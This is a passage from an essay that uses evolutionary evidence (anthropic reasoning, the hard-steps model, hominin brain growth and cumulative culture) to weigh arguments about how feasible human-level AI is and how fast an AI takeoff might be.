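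Birds and mammals probably inherited neurons, a simple pallium and many inhibitory cell types, then evolved their more complex circuits separately. This suggests that more than one way of wiring a brain can support complex thought. However, the studies looked at animals such as chickens and mice, which are not especially clever. The findings therefore cover the circuits that crows and apes started from, but not the later changes that made them cleverer than their relatives.

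### If evolution managed it, can engineers?

Moravec and Chalmers both argued that engineers can match evolution's success in producing intelligence. The more plausible version of the argument treats evolution as a guide to how hard the problem is. It does not require engineers to repeat natural selection on computers, which might take far more computing power than anyone has. Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, describe evolution as setting an upper bound on difficulty, so a problem that evolution can solve should be no harder for people, and often much easier.

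We don't know how hard it was for evolution to produce human-level intelligence. Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so its presence here is evidence that it isn't that hard. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because any beings able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however hard that was.

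#### Two ways to reason about your own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

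The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all the people God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

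Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Tails produces 100 times as many people, so before you learn your room number, you should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning the number favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel out.

| | Chance of heads before you learn your room | Chance of heads once you know it is one of the first ten |
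|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-sampling plus self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

To apply this to evolution, suppose that a thousand planets have life. On an easy theory, intelligence evolves on 500 of them, and on a hard theory it evolves on only one. With self-sampling from all civilisations, the fact that we evolved doesn't favour either theory, because under both, every civilisation would find that it had evolved. With self-indication, the odds of the easy theory against the hard one rise by a factor of 500, because the easy theory implies 500 times as many civilisations.

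Self-indication outweighs any ordinary evidence for the extreme hypothesis that only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> evolves human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence made this hypothesis a trillion trillion times as likely as easy evolution, someone who accepted self-indication should still be willing to risk ten billion dollars to win one cent by betting that it was false.

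However, self-indication favours theories that produce many observers who see what we see, not theories that make evolution as easy as possible. We see a planet where intelligence took billions of years to evolve and a sky with no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, fewer civilisations would see this.

The bigger problem with self-indication is that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain that we live in one. This is a good reason not to base the case for feasible AI on it. If we use self-sampling alone, we need evidence whose probability depends on how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

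### Why other clever animals are better evidence

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, is evidence of that kind. Any observers will find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestors, but they need not find it in distant relatives such as octopuses. Suppose that, once nervous systems exist, memory and tool use have a one-in-a-million chance of evolving on a planet. Any civilisation would still find both in its own ancestors, but it would be very unlikely to find that they had also evolved separately in distant relatives.

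The evidence can be strong. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, one theory is that 1% of planets with comparable observers have animals with echolocation, and another is that all of them do. Finding bats multiplies the odds of the second theory relative to the first by 100. Crows, elephants and octopuses likewise count against theories that complex learning and tool use could evolve from the first nervous systems only by extraordinary luck.

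But these animals could all have benefited from the same luck. They evolved on one planet, with the same geology and mass extinctions, and they all descend from an animal that already had a nervous system. An old inheritance can help later evolution, as it did with eyes. Humans, octopuses and flies have very different eyes, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share some of the genes that control eye development, both inherited from their common ancestor. That ancestor might also have had some obscure feature of nerve cells that hardly ever evolves and that made later brains possible.

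Clever animals may also think in ways that can't be extended to human-level thought. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat every human at chess but use methods that are hard to adapt to other tasks. A crow seems much more general than a chess program, so I would not give this objection much weight for crows. But nobody has shown that a larger crow brain could do science.

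Convergent evolution can't rule out a hard step between clever animals and humans, because no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman leaves three possibilities open: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, getting there from the level of a crow or chimpanzee takes a rare step, or the common ancestor of all these animals had a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

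The lack of a second technological species is weaker evidence for a rare evolutionary step than it seems. Technology spreads across a planet within thousands of years, while brains take millions of years to evolve. The first species to develop technology would therefore be alone even if several others were only a few million years behind. It might also drive its closest rivals to extinction, as humans may have done to the Neanderthals.

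### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to use how late intelligence appeared on Earth to infer how hard it was to evolve. Life took about four billion years to produce humans. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, which will probably make Earth too hot for complex life in about a billion years. Intelligence therefore took a large part of the time available. This looks like a coincidence, since the evolution of brains has no obvious connection with the ageing of stars.

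If intelligence usually evolved much faster than it did on Earth, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter thought it unlikely that the usual time happened to match the lifetime of a star. That left the possibility that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve, so that most planets become uninhabitable first. Intelligent life would then be extremely rare, and would tend to appear late on the few planets where it evolved.

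Carter suggested that the delay came from a few hard steps. A hard step is one that intelligence can't evolve without and that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If a planet has to pass *n* of them in order, its chance of finishing by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. Among planets that finish before their habitable period *T* runs out, the share that finish by time *t* is therefore

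*(t ÷ T)<sup>n</sup>*

If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and has 1.1 billion left, *t ÷ T* is 0.8. The share of successful planets that would have finished at least as early as Earth did is then 64% with two hard steps, 21% with seven, and about 1% with twenty. Intelligence could therefore have needed a handful of hard steps, but probably not dozens.

We can't use the dates of evolutionary steps to tell how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson explained why with an analogy. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about people who succeed. The three hardest locks would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. But in a typical success each of them takes about 15 to 20 minutes, because nobody who spent longer could have finished. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about as long in a typical success.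 Similarly, a step that took evolution a billion years might normally take two billion years or a trillion.

The model is more informative about where the hard steps were. On planets where intelligence evolves, these steps should be widely spaced in time. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the chance that any particular gap between consecutive steps is shorter than six million years is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that at most one hard step occurred after the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

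#### How rare does the model make intelligence?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a calculation in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021). They considered four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. They assumed almost nothing about how long each one normally takes, giving equal weight to every order of magnitude from a few minutes to 10<sup>19</sup> years. They then updated these estimates using the dates of the transitions on Earth, correcting for the fact that we could only have observed a planet where all four happened.

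Without the dates of evolutionary transitions on Earth, the estimated probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence before it becomes uninhabitable was 18%. Including the dates reduced this to 0.03%. Fast transitions fit badly with the long delays on Earth, but extremely slow transitions fit just as well as moderately slow ones.

This last point is also the main weakness of the result. We can't tell from the dates whether a step normally takes a hundred billion years or a billion times longer, so the starting assumptions decide how much weight the longer times get. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this. In a three-step model, giving even a 10% probability to intelligence having a better than 10% chance of evolving on a planet like Earth requires assuming that no step normally takes more than about 40 billion years. They consider that limit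 too strict. I think it is reasonable to be unsure how long the steps normally take, but then the conclusion that intelligence is "extremely rare" depends partly on how they chose to represent that uncertainty.

They also say that a second independent origin of a transition would change the result, because it would show that the transition isn't extremely rare. Multicellular life, for example, seems to have evolved more than 40 times. They treat intelligence as a single recent transition, but crows, elephants and octopuses each made much of that transition separately, so only the final part, from clever animals to humans, could still be a hard step.

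The timing is also mild evidence against the final part being a hard step. Clever animals have existed for roughly 100 million years, and Earth should stay habitable for about another billion. If the final part were a hard step, then on planets where it happened at all, it would be about equally likely to happen at any point in those 1.1 billion years, so the chance of it happening in the first 100 million would be only about 9%.

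#### Was Earth simply not ready?

Carter saw no particular reason why intelligence would have been delayed if it were easy to evolve. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) argue that there are several geological reasons. Humans could not have lived on Earth for most of its history. People need air with more than half of today's oxygen level, and Earth did not reliably have that until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of its history had passed. Fire needs almost 90% of today's level. Each step toward human intelligence may have followed fairly soon after conditions allowed it.

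They also question whether the steps were as unusual as they look. A trait that seems to have evolved once may have evolved several times, with only one lineage leaving descendants. Plants and algae carry out photosynthesis in structures that descend from bacteria, and biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired such structures only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired them separately around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived a billion years ago and died out, we would probably never have known about it.

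A successful lineage can also stop others from repeating its success by taking over the niche or by destroying the conditions it started from. Early life may have done both. Microbes that released oxygen changed the atmosphere in which life had begun, so life could not easily have begun again.

Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, but don't claim to have refuted it. Their alternative requires the changes in Earth's environment to have been likely as well. If the rise in oxygen was a rare accident, the hard steps were geological instead of biological, and intelligence is still rare. Astronomers may be able to test whether such a rise is rare by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets.

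Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which the later transitions were impossible until oxygen levels were high enough. Fast transitions became more plausible, but the model still assigned more than 60% of the probability to rates that gave a planet less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing intelligence. The starting assumptions again explain much of this, since in the four-step model they assigned 61% of the probability to chances that small before any dates were included.

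I think a lack of oxygen explains well why there were no clever animals two billion years ago, but it doesn't explain the most recent delay well, since there was enough oxygen for humans for some 300 million years before most of the clever lineages appeared. Brains may have needed that long to evolve through many ordinary improvements, none of them a hard step.

### Does a hard step for evolution slow down AI?

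Whether a hard step in evolution matters to AI developers depends on when it occurred. If the origin of life or of complex cells needed extraordinary luck, that explains why the universe looks empty, but it has no bearing on AI, because developers already have computers and don't have to evolve a cell.

A hard step in the design of early nervous systems would matter more. Neuroscientists have good mathematical models of single neurons, but the models could be missing a subtle feature that is essential for intelligence. Even so, people can study and dissect animals that already have the feature, which is much easier than finding it by chance.

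A hard step would be most worrying if it fell between chimpanzees and humans. Language is the usual candidate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider the possibility that it needed a rare combination of gene variants, none of which was useful alone. But if language was the hard step, AI developers have already passed it. Their systems learned to use language fluently from text that people had written, so developers never had to wait for the same combination.

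These points make human-level AI seem more feasible, but we can't infer from them how fast takeoff would be. Under the hard-steps model, a billion years could pass before one lucky event. Progress after that could be rapid, through ordinary selection, or slow, and intelligence would be equally rare either way.

Shulman concludes that if the hard steps in evolution came early, AI developers might get little warning between systems at the level of a mouse or chimpanzee and human-level ones. This is plausible, but it concerns progress up to human level, and takeoff starts there. It also assumes that AI passes through the same levels as animals did, but language models could write essays before robots could move around as well as a mouse.

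The evolutionary record has no examples of intelligence beyond human level. Selection effects can hide hard steps only in our own past, and no species has taken the steps that would come next. AI developers could still run into a hard step there. Shulman and Bostrom describe a related danger, in which an early type of nervous system spreads everywhere, keeps out better types, and turns out not to scale up to human-level intelligence. AI companies could similarly put most of their money into a type of system that stops improving, but unlike an animal lineage, they could go back and try a different design.

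## Does human evolution show accelerating returns to intelligence?

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee lineage. No other animals are known to have gone from roughly a chimpanzee's intelligence to science, so hominin fossils are the best evidence of how hard that step was. Yudkowsky uses these fossils to argue for a fast takeoff. He argues that if each gain in intelligence had required much more natural selection than the last, hominin evolution should have slowed down, and he sees no sign that it did. His critics reply that hominins pulled ahead because selection began to favour different abilities, or because they began building on each other's knowledge, and that AI development has no equivalent of either.

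### How fast did hominin brains grow?

The space inside a fossil skull shows roughly how large the brain was. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the earliest hominins at about 350 millilitres, slightly less than today's great apes. The ranges below for early *Homo* and *Homo erectus* come from *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*, and the averages for Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* from *Human brains have shrunk* (2023).

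| Hominin | When it lived | Brain volume (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | From about 7 million years ago | 350 |
| *Australopithecus* | About 4 to 2 million years ago | 450 |
| *Homo habilis* and other early *Homo* | From at least 2.5 million years ago | 500–750 |
| *Homo erectus*, after its earliest populations | From a little under 2 million years ago | 900–1,150 |
| Later Neanderthals | After 115,000 years ago | 1,460 |
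| *Homo sapiens* in the Ice Age | 300,000 to 12,000 years ago | 1,460 |
| *Homo sapiens* today | | 1,330 |

Not every lineage followed this trend. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes *Homo floresiensis*, which lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago. Its brain was about 430 ml, no larger than an ape's, yet it made sophisticated tools.

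Researchers disagree about whether brains grew gradually or in steps. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils. Brains in this series hardly changed in size from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, then grew for half a million years. They stayed about the same size until roughly 700,000 years ago, then grew again until near the end of the Ice Age.

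Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that brains grew gradually relative to body size within each species, rather than jumping when new species appeared. They separated changes within species from differences between species, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different possible family trees, dates and body weights. Brains also grew faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* likewise found that accelerating growth fits the data best.

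An earlier study cited in *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) found that the growth of hominin brain size looks steady over millions of years but consists of shorter bursts and pauses. The study attributed 64 to 88% of the long-term increase to growth within lineages, and the rest to changes in which lineages existed. The exact pattern depends on the timescale, but there is fairly good evidence that growth sped up.

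The apparent shrinkage of the human brain since the Ice Age is more controversial. In 2021 DeSilva and colleagues dated it to about 3,000 years ago and suggested that people in complex societies could manage with smaller brains because they could rely on what others knew. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, objected that more than half of the 987 skulls in that study came from the last century, and only 23 dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When they averaged the skulls by century, they found no change in brain size over 300,000 years.

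*Human brains have shrunk* argues that this kind of averaging gives a century with one skull as much weight as a century with hundreds. A direct comparison of Ice Age and modern skulls shows a loss of 100 to 150 ml, and a separate study of 14,000 skulls found the same. The shrinkage is probably real, though its date is much less certain, and smaller bodies may explain some of it. Either way, people invented writing and science without any increase in brain size.

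#### Why did they grow?

Brain growth alone doesn't show that selection favoured intelligence. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, measured 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones and tested which of six evolutionary processes best explained the changes. Steady selection in one direction explained them poorly. The main change in braincase shape fitted a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go either way, while braincase size fitted selection for staying the same. Hubbe and Harvati suggest that brains grew when richer food or other changes relaxed a limit that had kept them small.

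This is weak evidence against selection for larger brains. The statistical method favours simple explanations, and each lineage contained only five or six groups of fossils, the oldest of which had just two skulls. Hubbe and Harvati accept that they may have too little data to detect short bursts of selection, and Gingerich's fossils suggest such bursts occurred.

*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a simulation that tries to reproduce the evolution of human brain size. Its simulated females divide their energy between their brains, their ovaries and the rest of their bodies. Larger brains let them learn more skills for getting food. The researchers searched for the mix of problems that produced the most realistic brain and body sizes. For *Homo sapiens*, the best mix was 60% problems that an individual solves alone, 30% that she solves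 with a partner, and 10% competition between groups. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, because individuals could rely on each other's skills.

In this simulation, brains grow as a by-product of selection for fertility. But the modellers assumed that intelligence has no effect on survival and that fertility depends directly only on the ovaries. The result therefore shows only that human-sized brains could evolve this way.

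### Yudkowsky's argument from the fossils

Yudkowsky begins with brain size, which he thinks grew in hominins because better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as more efficient bulbs can lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on it in total. If so, the returns to intelligence can't have been falling sharply. Hominin brains also grew only about fourfold, and he argues that they would have had to grow far more if every step up in intelligence required exponentially more hardware.

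The fourfold figure is good evidence against the most pessimistic view of hardware, at least up to human level. The rest of the inference is weaker, since richer food could also explain the growth. In every version of the simulation that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe, the returns to learning diminish, so each new skill helps less than the one before. Brains can still reach human size, but only if the returns diminish slowly. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that returns didn't fall sharply, but it also shows that brains can grow a great deal without accelerating returns.

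#### Did later gains take longer?

Yudkowsky next argues that if improvements had become ten times harder to find, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By his dates, the earlier step took 3.2 million years and the later one only 1.8 million. Early *Homo erectus* had a brain of roughly 800 ml, so brain volume grew by about 20% per million years during the earlier step and by about a third per million years during the later one.

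Stone tools give some idea of what hominins could do with their brains, which brain volume doesn't measure. According to Ben-Dor and Barkai, the number of steps needed to make a tool hardly changed until about 600,000 years ago, then rose. That also looks like acceleration, but better teaching could have produced it without any change in individual intelligence.

A more basic problem is that the time a change took doesn't show how hard it was. Gingerich estimates that average brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, sometimes up and sometimes down. The whole increase over 3.2 million years was about 13 standard deviations. If every change had been in the same direction,

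*13.3 ÷ 0.152 ≈ 87 generations*

would have been enough, or about 2,200 years. No population could have kept that up in reality, because it would have run out of useful genetic variation. But the gap between two thousand years and three million is so large that the pace probably depended mostly on how often, and how strongly, selection favoured larger brains.

#### What if selection became stronger?

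Yudkowsky concedes that selection on brains almost certainly intensified. As hominins did more with their brains, their success depended more on having better ones. He considers the possibility that selection on brains was a thousand times stronger during the last 1.8 million years than before. Improvements could then have become much harder to find without taking any longer, because the stronger selection would have offset the added difficulty.

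He replies that natural selection can't make much use of tiny advantages. A new gene variant that raises fitness by 1% has about a 2% chance of spreading through the population, and one that raises it by 0.01% has about a 0.02% chance. If the returns from each mutation had fallen sharply, evolution would have nearly stopped.

But this argument limits how far the *fitness* gain from a mutation could have fallen, while AI developers care about the gain in ability. The two are related roughly as follows:

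*fitness gain = gain in ability × fitness gained per unit of ability*

Stronger selection for intelligence means the last term went up. If it rose tenfold, a mutation that added a tenth as much ability would have been as likely to spread as the larger one was before. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen through runaway sexual selection, in which everyone prefers the cleverest mates, but he thinks finding diminishing returns takes a "baroque" reading of the evidence. That reading doesn't seem baroque, because any change that made intelligence matter more, such as a greater dependence on tools, would have had the same effect as sexual selection.

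He has better evidence from brain anatomy. Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with no major new organ. If one improvement is useful only in combination with another, it can't spread until the other is common, and hominins had only a few hundred thousand generations. Even very strong selection could therefore have produced only a limited amount of new machinery. This makes it more likely that a modest set of changes separates humans from chimpanzees, though nobody knows how hard those changes were to find.

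#### Did only one species get ahead?

Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that rivals would have caught up if returns had been falling. Fossils suggest that some did. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles give an average brain size of 1,241 ml for early Neanderthals who lived in Spain about 400,000 years ago, and sizes of 1,600 to 1,700 ml for several later Neanderthals. Later Neanderthals had brains as large on average as those of Ice Age *Homo sapiens*, even though much of the growth happened after the two lineages had split. They died out about 40,000 years ago. The gap between humans and the next most intelligent species is so wide today partly because the species in between are extinct.

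Neanderthals inherited most of their abilities from the same ancestors as *Homo sapiens*, so they don't show that chimpanzees could have caught up too. They do suggest that several related lineages were responding to similar pressures, which is hard to explain if a single lucky breakthrough in one species caused brains to grow. These pressures could have enlarged brains in all of those lineages whether returns to intelligence were rising or gently falling.

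### Were chimpanzees selected for the wrong things?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that the human leap reflects a change in what selection favoured. Richard Ngo, who quotes him at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, later named this the *changing selection pressures argument*.

A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on designing technology, doing science or passing on knowledge. Fairly simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but selection for them was weak. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, and a person who shares knowledge may barely benefit from doing so, even though humanity as a whole benefits enormously. When circumstances changed and selection began to favour these abilities, they improved very quickly, because the easy improvements were still available.

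Christiano thinks AI development differs from human evolution because developers work on whatever makes their systems more useful. He expects them to exploit any large, easy improvement before long, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. Ngo points out that even this smooth takeoff is much faster than most people expect.

The fossils fit this argument reasonably well. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite an analysis of 251 series of fossil measurements from 53 lineages, only 5% of which were best explained by steady change in one direction. A more sensitive method raised this to 13%. Such trends usually seem too brief to show up in fossils, but the hominin trend toward larger brains lasted about two million years, so something unusual seems to have kept favouring it.

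In discussing Christiano's argument, Ngo very roughly estimates a 50% chance that simple changes could have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will pursue every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful.

Ngo's doubts about developers seem well founded. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple ones. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had seen chimpanzees but not human culture would have predicted how powerful culture could be.

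A late discovery can also have a larger effect. Some ideas save computing power, and they matter less as it steadily grows. Others let developers get more out of whatever computing power they have. If developers discover such an idea after hardware has improved a hundredfold, the jump in capability will be much larger than if they had found it at the start.

Developers also don't train AI systems directly for usefulness. They might train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over to others, as they did with GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict text. Like natural selection, this kind of training rewards one thing and produces other abilities along the way. Some of these abilities could improve abruptly even though developers wanted them all along.

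These objections weaken Christiano's argument but don't refute it. Developers test their systems for many abilities they didn't directly train, and can start working on a valuable one within weeks of noticing it. Natural selection can't favor an ability because it might be useful later. People can also make up for an AI system's weaknesses, so it can be useful before it is good at everything, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself. Long neglect is therefore less likely in AI than in evolution, but a neglected idea could still cause a jump in capability.

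A comment under *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes a thought experiment in which breeders always select the monkeys that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect much smoother progress than in human evolution, while the commenter leans slightly towards expecting a similar leap. Which outcome is more likely depends largely on why non-human animals have so little culture.

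### How culture adds up

Many animals learn from each other, but they rarely build on what they learn, so they have little or no cumulative culture. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of young children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each giving a better reward than the last. After 30 hours only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the final stage, and no capuchin ever did. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught each other, copied each other's actions and shared their rewards, which the chimpanzees and capuchins rarely did.

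Teaching also seems to help with the kind of skill early hominins needed. In a 2015 experiment by Thomas Morgan and colleagues, people learned to strike sharp flakes from stone. Those whose teachers could talk to them did much better than those who could only study finished flakes.

#### Do small populations lose their skills?

Knowledge can also disappear. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in north-west Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They went without both for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skills. The survivors were as intelligent as their parents, but they could not easily reinvent what their parents had known.

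Tasmania is a more disputed case. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and over the following millennia its few thousand inhabitants stopped making bone tools and catching fish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that there were too few of them to maintain their skills. In his model, most learners end up slightly worse than the expert they copy, but a few do better through luck or insight. A large population has enough of these exceptions to keep improving, while a small one gradually loses skills.

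Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected this account in 2016. Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because they had better sources of food, rather than because they lost the skill. Some studies have found a link between population size and tool complexity among Pacific islands, but several studies of hunter-gatherers have found none. Population size may well matter, but Tasmania is weak evidence for how much.

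#### Why a small improvement could have a large effect

Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. Culture may not be very useful to animals that lack other human skills (40%), selection may not favour it directly (45%), or it may be too complex for them to evolve (15%). Only the second explanation clearly supports Christiano's view.

The usefulness of culture could rise abruptly because it depends so heavily on accurate copying. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about ten learners on average. At 95% it lasts for about twenty. The same arithmetic applies to a whole body of knowledge. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction *f* of what the last one knew and discovers a fixed amount *d*. The total then levels off at

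*d ÷ (1 − f)*

| Share of knowledge passed on | Total knowledge, in generations of discovery |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

People who know more also tend to discover more. Suppose that each generation also makes discoveries worth 10% of what the previous generation knew. If it keeps 89% of the old knowledge, losses still exceed these additional discoveries and the total eventually levels off, but if it keeps 91%, the total grows without limit. A very small improvement in copying can therefore be enough to keep a species' knowledge growing. Growth is slow at first, at about 1% per generation, but it still doubles the total in less than 2,000 years, which is very quick by evolutionary standards.

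A larger brain can learn and remember more from others, but that ability has little value if nobody else knows much. In 2018, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated animals that could either work things out alone or learn from each other. In many conditions, brains stopped growing at a modest size. In a narrow range of conditions, which required accurate copying and enough knowledge worth copying, brains and culture kept enlarging each other.

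Similarly, the simulation that González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe produced brains as large as those of *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals only if returns to learning started diminishing more slowly at some point after *Homo erectus*. They think cumulative culture could explain this, since skilled individuals would still have had plenty to learn from others. If so, larger brains became more valuable because there was more to learn, not because better brain designs had become easier to find.

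### Does AI training have the same bottleneck?

In his 2023 essay *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn*, Quintin Pope used culture to argue that human evolution provides almost no evidence about whether AI will improve suddenly. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in AI abilities after which current safety methods might no longer work.

Animals learn throughout their lives, but when they die, nearly everything they have learned is lost. Only their genes carry over, and these change very slowly. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

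*2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.3 billion updates*

Natural selection makes one update per generation. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, culture could advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. This didn't require a sudden improvement in brains, because they already learned quickly and culture kept some of that learning from being lost when people died.

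AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of the computing power for a new model into one large training run, instead of training millions of small models, deleting them all and keeping only slight changes to the starting design. They do usually train each major new model from scratch, but they would not gain much if they could avoid it. If every model uses ten times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier ones together used only

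*1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9*

as much as the newest, or about 11%. Reusing all of that earlier work would be a modest improvement, not a hundred-thousandfold one.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AI systems could speed up AI research, or run experiments and learn from the results much faster than people can. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and he thinks evidence from AI development is a better guide to them than evolution is.

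*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* disputes the claim that knowing what caused the human leap makes the comparison with AI irrelevant. It argues that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons, since the causes are never exactly the same. That is a fair general point about evidence. But if Pope is right about the cause, the size of the human leap still can't be used to estimate the size of a leap in AI, because the hundred-thousandfold factor comes from how much learning was being lost before that leap.

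A more damaging objection is that the bottleneck was never complete, because other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Chimpanzees learn to use tools from each other, and many songbirds learn their songs from adults. The human leap must therefore have come from passing on knowledge accurately enough, and on a large enough scale, for it to build up, rather than simply from being able to pass it on. That looks more like the threshold in the copying example, where gradual improvement has a sudden effect, and AI development could have thresholds of that kind too.

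AI systems also have a bottleneck in passing on what they learn. A model can spend hours working through a problem, but this usually doesn't change its parameters, so it loses what it worked out unless someone saves the result or uses it in later training. Animals lose knowledge in a similar way when they die without passing it on. The waste in AI is far less than a billionfold, and developers already recover some of it by training new models on the best work of older ones. Better ways of keeping what systems learn while working could still speed up progress noticeably, even if the effect were far smaller than the human leap.

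### Was the human leap a one-time gain?

If culture explains most of the leap, then a single human brain may not be so much better than a chimpanzee's, because humans are far more numerous and pool their knowledge. Yudkowsky sees that this could undermine his own case. Nuclear weapons, for example, came from centuries of work by a large, literate population, and the more we credit them to population size and writing, the less we can credit them to better brains. And if the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, humans have already crossed it, so a better brain or AI system can't gain by crossing it again.

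He replies that humans may have only just crossed it. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, and much of it is lost. He imagines thousands of Einsteins who could copy complete skills into each other's minds. He concedes that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect. But he doubts this, because printing only improved on writing and yet seems to have been followed by larger gains than writing itself had brought.

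General intelligence may be another one-time gain, if any mind that reaches the human level can understand anything given enough time. Yudkowsky doubts this because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. A person could in principle simulate a mathematician's brain by following written instructions one step at a time, without understanding the mathematics. If there is a threshold beyond which a mind can understand anything, humans don't seem to have passed it.

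The copying example suggests that further improvements would still matter, but only by speeding up existing growth. Suppose people pass on 95% of what they know and each generation adds another 10%, so knowledge grows by 5% per generation. Perfect copying would raise this to 10%, which is a large gain. But it would not repeat the earlier change from knowledge that levels off to knowledge that keeps growing, which can happen only once.

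Copying skills would save even more time than copying knowledge. A scientist needs at least two decades of education before adding much to a field, while a copy of a trained AI system has all of its skills immediately. If knowledge grows by 10% per generation, it doubles in about 180 years when a generation lasts 25 years, and in about seven months when a generation lasts one month. The seven-month figure assumes that AI systems could also make a human generation's worth of discoveries in a month, which faster copying alone would not allow.

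AI systems also face limits on what they can copy. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, but if each then learns something different, developers can't simply add the results together. They also usually can't move a model's parameters into a successor with a different design, so they have to train the successor. Some of the training data is text and other examples that older systems produced, which makes the process closer to teaching than to copying.

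## How does natural selection differ from engineering as a way of finding designs?

Natural selection and engineering can both turn a poor design into a good one, but selection usually takes far longer. Biologists can estimate how long, because the mathematics of how gene variants spread is fairly simple.

### How long does a useful mutation take to spread?

A new mutation starts in one individual, which may die young for reasons unrelated to it. Most useful mutations disappear this way within a few generations. The few that survive eventually spread to every member of the population, which is called fixation.

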